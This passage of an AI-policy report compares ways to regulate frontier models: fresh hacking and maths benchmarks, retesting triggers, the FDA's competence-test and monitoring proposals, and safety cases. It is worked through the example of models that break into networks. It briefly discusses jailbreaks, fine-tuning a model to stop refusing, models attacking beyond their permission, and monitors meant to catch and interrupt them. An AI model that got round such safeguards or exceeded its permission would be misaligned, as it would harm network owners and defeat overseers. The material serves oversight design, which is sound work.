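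A law could instead describe how to make the test. For hacking, it might require tasks based on software flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, a stated budget per task, and a pass mark tied to what an attacker could do with the result. OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench shows that fresh material is available. Testers could replace the tasks every few months without a change to the law.

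Mathematics offers a clear template for such a rule. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. No model could have memorised the solutions, because none existed, and all models work under the same published conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other AIs solved none. These problems will stop being useful as tests once people and AI systems solve them and publish the answers, but new ones could be chosen the same way.

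Naming a method solves most of the problems caused by expiry, but it also gives considerable power to whoever chooses the tasks. An official could make a test easier by choosing simple flaws, and unusually difficult ones could make a dangerous model look harmless. The law should therefore require several models to be tested on both the old and new tasks, so that officials can adjust the pass mark for any change in difficulty. An independent body should also keep the tasks secret until after the test.

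Keeping a test secret from developers may be harder than it sounds. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch had withheld, solving 55% of them against 25% of the others, so there is no sign that access helped. But a regulator shouldn't have to rely on checking afterward, and could avoid the question by paying for its own tests.

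### When a pass should lapse

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Better software can have this effect, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, and lower prices can have a similar one. If the price per token fell to a twentieth, an attacker who could once afford 2.5 million tokens could afford 50 million. By the Institute's estimates, that increase would take a model from two-hour hacking tasks to 14-hour ones.

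A model that passed its tests may become more useful to an attacker each time a better model comes out. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote software that guided weaker ones through tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The weaker models' scores rose substantially, though the stronger the model being helped, the less it gained. An attacker could often just use the better model, but might prefer the old one if it has weaker safeguards or is free to download.

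Developers update their models too often to repeat an eight-week laboratory trial every time. A regulator could define in advance which changes are small enough for a quick check and which are large enough to require a full test.

| Trigger | What the developer would retest |
|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Quick checks before release, compared with the last version that had a full test; the full test if any score rises by more than a set amount |
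| New tools, longer memory or a larger budget per task | Dangerous abilities, with the new equipment |
| A service that lets customers train the model | A version trained to stop refusing and to excel at the hazard |
| A price cut that puts the next tested budget within an attacker's reach | Dangerous abilities at the larger budget |
| A new elicitation technique or jailbreak that works on similar models | The ability or safeguard that it affects |

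Comparing against the last fully tested version stops a developer from making a large change in many small steps. The "set amount" would have to exceed the ordinary variation between runs, or developers would spend their time investigating noise. It would also need to be a number, because a word such as "material" in the EU's Code leaves much of the judgement to the company.

Such triggers would solve most of the problem for models that run on a developer's own computers, because the developer knows when it changes the product and can withdraw it after a bad result. They depend on honest reporting, so inspectors would need access to the log of updates. For an open-weight model, a later test can warn the public, but the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The test before release therefore has to cover the full range of plausible changes, with a larger margin for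 techniques nobody has invented yet.

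## Asking for evidence without a complete list of hazards

A regulator that cannot list every hazard can still ask a developer for evidence. It could test whether a product is competent across a broad range of tasks, require a written argument that the product is safe, or accept less evidence before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public about using competence tests and monitoring for medical devices based on generative AI. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to submit written safety arguments since the 1990s.

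All three ideas sound reasonable in general terms, so it helps to apply them to one hazard, such as a model that could help someone attack a company's network. OpenAI's two Astra models have already broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The draft table has a fairly good entry for this hazard, so to improve on it, an alternative has to do something the entry cannot.

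### Why the FDA is looking beyond special controls

The special controls for IDx-DR work because the software takes one kind of picture and gives one of three answers. A device built on a language model may accept anything a patient types, perform several tasks in one conversation and answer similar questions differently, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains. The device's behaviour can also change when an outside company updates the underlying model.

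Nobody could test every possible input. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, and patients also phrase their questions differently. In earlier slides, the FDA gave open-ended inputs and outputs as one reason it is hard to define a product's intended use.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance. It sets no evidence requirements and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. The most detailed summary is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA's reasoning starts from how doctors are assessed. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills rather than every case the doctor might meet, and senior colleagues then watch the doctor work.

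The FDA could write a competence test into the special controls for a new type of device, so the test would not necessarily replace those controls. The list would then start from areas of ability, such as recognising an emergency, instead of particular harms.

### Two axes for judging risk

The paper's first step is to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from providing information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. The device's position would determine how much evidence the maker needs.

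Recommending a cream for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high, even though the software only produces words. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Reviewers would also consider how a conversation might drift from general information into instructions.

The first axis works well for network attacks. A model might explain a type of software flaw, tell the user which server to attack, run an attack while the user approves each step, or carry out the whole attack on its own, as the Astra models can.

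The second axis doesn't work because it measures the harm from a wrong output, and when a criminal uses a model to break into a network, the harm comes from a correct output. A regulator would instead have to ask how bad the result would be if the model did exactly what the user wanted.

### Ten areas of competence

The FDA would then have the maker test up to ten areas, depending on the device's purpose and risk. The right-hand column below adds the closest equivalent question about a model with hacking skills.

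| Area | What the FDA would examine in a medical device | Nearest question for network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Spots emergencies in time without sending everyone to hospital | Does it notice that a request is part of an attack, without refusing ordinary security work? |
| Staying within scope | Resists manipulation and drift; refusing too much also counts as failure | Does it stay inside the systems it has permission to test? |
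| Handling uncertainty | Avoids false confidence and defers to a clinician | Does it ask when permission is unclear? |
| Knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions | How much does it know about breaking in? |
| Gathering information | Asks the right follow-up questions | How well can it map an unfamiliar network? |
| Calculation | Doses, units and implausible values | Little equivalent |
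| Communication | Language that patients understand, without coercion | Does it report accurately what it did? |
| Reliability | Consistent answers to reworded questions and in long conversations | Does it still refuse when an attacker rewords a request? |
| Performance across groups | Dialects, accents and levels of literacy | Does it refuse equally well in every language? |
| Acting over many steps | Plans safely and stops for human approval before irreversible actions | Does it stop before deleting or changing anything? |

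A doctor should score as high as possible on knowledge and on gathering information, but a high score on the same measures is a warning sign in a model that criminals might use. A regulator could therefore use a competence test to measure how well a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold, but would still need a separate test of dangerous ability.

The total score could also mislead. A device that scored 100% in nine areas and zero in recognising emergencies would average 90%. The FDA would have to set a minimum for each area, and probably for the most dangerous situations within it.

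A deeper weakness of the comparison with doctors is that a sample of a language model's answers is a poorer guide to the rest. Examiners can test doctors on a sample of cases because human abilities tend to be correlated, so a doctor who handles ten difficult cases well will rarely fail an easy eleventh. A language model can answer a hard question and then fail an easier version of it.

### From test questions to real patients

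A good score may not predict how a device performs in a clinic, so the FDA describes five ways to check whether it does, each more realistic or closer to patients than the last. The maker could run the device on past patients' records, or use "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but its answers do not affect care. The maker could also have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge the device's answers in real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

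A company that sells an AI security assistant could follow the same steps. It could replay old customer requests, let the model propose commands on a live network without running them, and hire experts to pose as attackers. The AI Security Institute's simulated network is similar to a test with actors, since it is realistic but puts no real business at risk. The prospective study has no acceptable version for misuse, because it would mean letting criminals attack real companies to see how many succeed.

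The FDA would test the finished device, with its instructions, filters and user interface, rather than the foundation model alone. Because the device's maker may know little about that model, the FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" from the model's developer. The file would confidentially give the agency information such as known failures, safeguards and commitments to announce updates. The device's maker would still have to prove its product safe. The FDA asks how to make the file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A regulator of frontier models would do better to make such a file compulsory.

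### The responses to the FDA's paper

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert, had already raised one of the best objections in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz points out that makers normally derive their pass marks from design requirements, which state what a product must do. The FDA wants makers to fix pass marks before testing, but does not explain how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz argues that this question should be settled before any discussion of risk or test methods.

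The FDA does suggest some comparisons. For open-ended answers, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency also asks whether to compare a device with the care a patient would get without it. A device can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a device recognises 80% of emergencies, a typical clinician 90%, and patients on their own 50%. The device would fail if compared with the clinician but pass if compared with no care. Lenz is right that someone has to choose one of these standards before a test result means anything.

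The choice is even harder for network attacks. A regulator could require a model to exceed its permission no more often than the human contractors who test companies' security. But a model may work on thousands of networks at a time, while a contractor works on one.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that companies might design products around the lines on the grid instead of the actual risks. The Chamber also wants the FDA to test specific tasks, because it says "competency" implies a general, human-like ability. The Chamber represents device makers and model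 developers, but its argument about the word is sound, given how unevenly these models perform.

Doubts about legal authority mostly concern oversight after sale. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but those for later monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors, and a federal examination for software that replaces a doctor is close to licensing. A frontier AI regulator would face a simpler problem because Congress would have to create all of its powers.

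### Whether the FDA has cleared a device with a language model

Sources disagree about whether any device of this kind is already on the market. On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app, which the company called the first medical software to use "patient-facing" large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But after the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

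The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc (file K253281) in a letter of December 23, 2025, finding it substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. A doctor sets a treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar and symptoms, and the software calculates the next insulin dose from the plan. Unlike d-Nav, UpDoc lets patients report their data by voice or chat. Neither the letter nor the attached company summary mentions a language model.

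The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't mention one either. It requires later updates to keep the dosing logic "deterministic", so that the same data always produce the same dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

The disagreement is probably about a definition. According to DataGuidance's *USA* (2024), the FDA that year used "generative AI-enabled device" to mean a device in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". The spokesperson did not mention UpDoc, but an app whose medical output comes from a fixed algorithm could fall outside that definition. The FDA has therefore cleared a device that, by its maker's account, uses a language model to talk to patients, but not one whose medical advice is generated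 by a language model.

This also explains why UpDoc needed no clinical trial. The company tested the software and checked that patients and doctors could use it safely. Its plan for updates requires a 100% pass rate on automated tests and no errors in converting units, which is realistic for a fixed formula but not for free conversation. The conversation still carries some risk, because the right formula gives the wrong dose if the app mistakes "one-fifteen" for "one-fifty".

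A developer could limit network attacks in a similar way. A security assistant might discuss problems freely while a separate, fixed program allowed it to run only approved commands. That design would suit a product with one job, but buyers of a general-purpose model choose its tools themselves.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A developer can make a safety case without a fixed list of tests. It states a claim, such as "releasing this model will not make successful attacks on company networks materially more likely", argues that the claim is true if several narrower claims are true, and gives evidence for each of those.

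| Narrower claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot use the model for serious attacks | Filters and account checks make misuse cost more than it is worth | Independent experts attack the finished product with a set budget |
| Thieves cannot get the model's weights | Security is a match for the most skilled likely thieves | Audits and attempted break-ins |
| The model will not attack networks on its own | It stays within its permission, and monitors stop it if it does not | Tests of conduct, and of how many planted attacks the monitors catch |

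For a weaker model, the developer could instead argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways a model could contribute to an attack, chooses tasks that represent each way, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never beat the Institute's hardest network, might have supported part of this argument, but results for the Astra models could not.

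The table of claims does not cover the possibility that an employee of the developer could misuse a version without safeguards. If a list of required tests has the same gap, a developer that passes every test has complied with the law. In a safety case, the gap is a flaw in the developer's own argument, and a reviewer can reject the case because of it. A safety case makes the developer responsible for looking for such gaps, but it does not solve the problem of unforeseen hazards, because someone still has to notice them.

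Setting out the argument also shows how much depends on each part. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Safeguards that back each other up make failure less likely. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 10% of those the filter misses, 1% get through. But if both miss the same attacks, such as those split into harmless-looking requests, up to 10% may get through. A good reviewer would therefore ask for evidence that the two fail for different reasons.

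### The record in older industries

Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which an explosion and fires on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators be required to show how they controlled major hazards, and regulations in 1992 required a safety case for each installation. Nuclear sites, railways and military equipment have similar systems. It is hard to tell how much safety cases have achieved, because the industries that adopted them usually changed their equipment, training and inspections at the same time.

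The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its contractors had finished the safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as complete. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

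Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe. A test with a fixed pass mark offers some protection against this bias because a developer can fail it, whereas a developer whose safety case runs into trouble can rewrite the argument and keep the conclusion.

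### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers and developers have begun to use the method for AI. In 2025 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sketched a safety case for safeguards against misuse, in which testers measure how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards and a model of attackers' behaviour converts that effort into an estimate of risk. The estimate can change after release if someone finds an easier attack. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has called for a safety case review before the public release of a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, and METR reviewed the report.

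Anthropic's 2026 risk reports show Leveson's problem and one remedy. Anthropic twice concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress, and METR, a separate organisation, questioned the conclusion both times. Anthropic may have reached both conclusions in good faith, but they also created less trouble for the company than the alternative. Outsiders learned about the weaknesses because METR had looked for them.

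A regulator that accepts safety cases should therefore pay a second team, with the same access as the developer, to write the case that the model is unsafe. The developer should also have to state in advance what would prove its argument wrong. The EU's Code of Practice already has a version of this rule for Model Reports. For the network hazard, the developer might state that its argument fails if an outside expert gets a complete attack past the safeguards for less than $10,000.

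### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The FDA's most controversial question is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring after sale. Innolitics, whose author proposed this trade to the agency in 2024, argues that a trial before release tests one version of a product in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. This trade also saves companies money before they have any income. Innolitics sells its services to such companies, but the argument has some force for products that change every few months.

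The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the original tests on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch the data for signs that performance is declining. The original tests would provide the baseline, according to Hall Render, so monitoring could not replace them completely.

Whether the trade is reasonable depends partly on how many serious errors occur before reviewers find one. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of conversations and recognise every serious error they see. On average, about 100 serious errors will occur before they find the first. The average is the same whether errors are common or rare, but rarer errors take longer to reach it. If the reviewers recognise only half of the serious errors they read, the average doubles to 200.

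A useful product may be acceptable even if it gives bad advice on a skin cream 100 times, but not if the bad advice kills patients. Review can prevent the first death only if reviewers check each answer before the patient sees it.

| Harm | How quickly would anyone notice? | Can anyone undo it? | Is the trade reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice on a mild rash | Within days | Usually | Yes |
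| Biased ranking of job applicants | After months, from statistics | Partly | Yes, for a limited trial with compensation |
| Wrong insulin advice | Within hours | Not always | Only if something else limits the dose |
| An attack on a company network | Possibly never | Stolen data stay stolen | Only for vetted users, with monitors that can interrupt the model |
| Help with making a biological weapon | Possibly not until its release | No | No |

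GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the simulated network, so an attacker could complete ten such runs between weekly reviews. A monitor has to be able to stop the model during the attack. But such a monitor is a safeguard, and the developer needs to show before release that it works. The developer cannot monitor a model whose weights have been stolen or openly released.

Releasing a product to a small group first can limit reversible harms. If only 1,000 patients use a device, it can give bad skin advice to at most 1,000 people. A small release doesn't limit the harm from biological weapons in the same way, because a single user who succeeded in making one could harm people far beyond the group. Early monitoring would also be falsely reassuring, because a year could pass without an attack while someone was still preparing one.

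Even for suitable harms, the trade depends on somebody doing the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". By the time monitoring finds a problem, the company is earning money from the product and patients may rely on it, so a regulator will find it harder to act than before release.

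Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. The agency has gone further in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some digital health products from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Some therapy patients are at risk of suicide, so exempting this product is doubtful unless the company has already shown that the agent recognises a crisis and brings in a human.

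### Where a table would fit

None of these approaches requires a regulator to give up its list of known hazards. The list would have a different job in each.

| Approach | What the table would contain | Example for network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Competence test | A minimum score for each area, with separate rows for dangerous abilities | The model never leaves the systems it has permission to test in 3,000 varied, unseen tasks; a separate test measures whether it can break into a hardened network |
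| Safety case | Evidence that every case must include | The break-in test, plus an attack on the safeguards with a set budget; the developer must find and address any other route itself |
| Monitoring | Warning signs, and the response to each, fixed before release | After one confirmed intrusion by a vetted user, the developer suspends the version with fewer safeguards until it finds the cause |

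The 3,000 tasks in the competence test would support an upper bound of about 0.1% on the violation rate if the tasks were independent.

The table would stop a developer from leaving an inconvenient test out of its safety case. The Nimrod's contractors could not have presented their work as complete if a regulator had required a result for each known hazard and refused to accept "open" as an answer. The developer would still have to argue that the required tests were enough for its particular model, which would discourage it from treating the table as a complete list.

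For monitoring, the regulator would need to agree on the response with the developer before either knew what the data would show. A developer might reasonably dispute whether a customer's intrusion had much to do with its model, but the version with fewer safeguards would stay off during the dispute.
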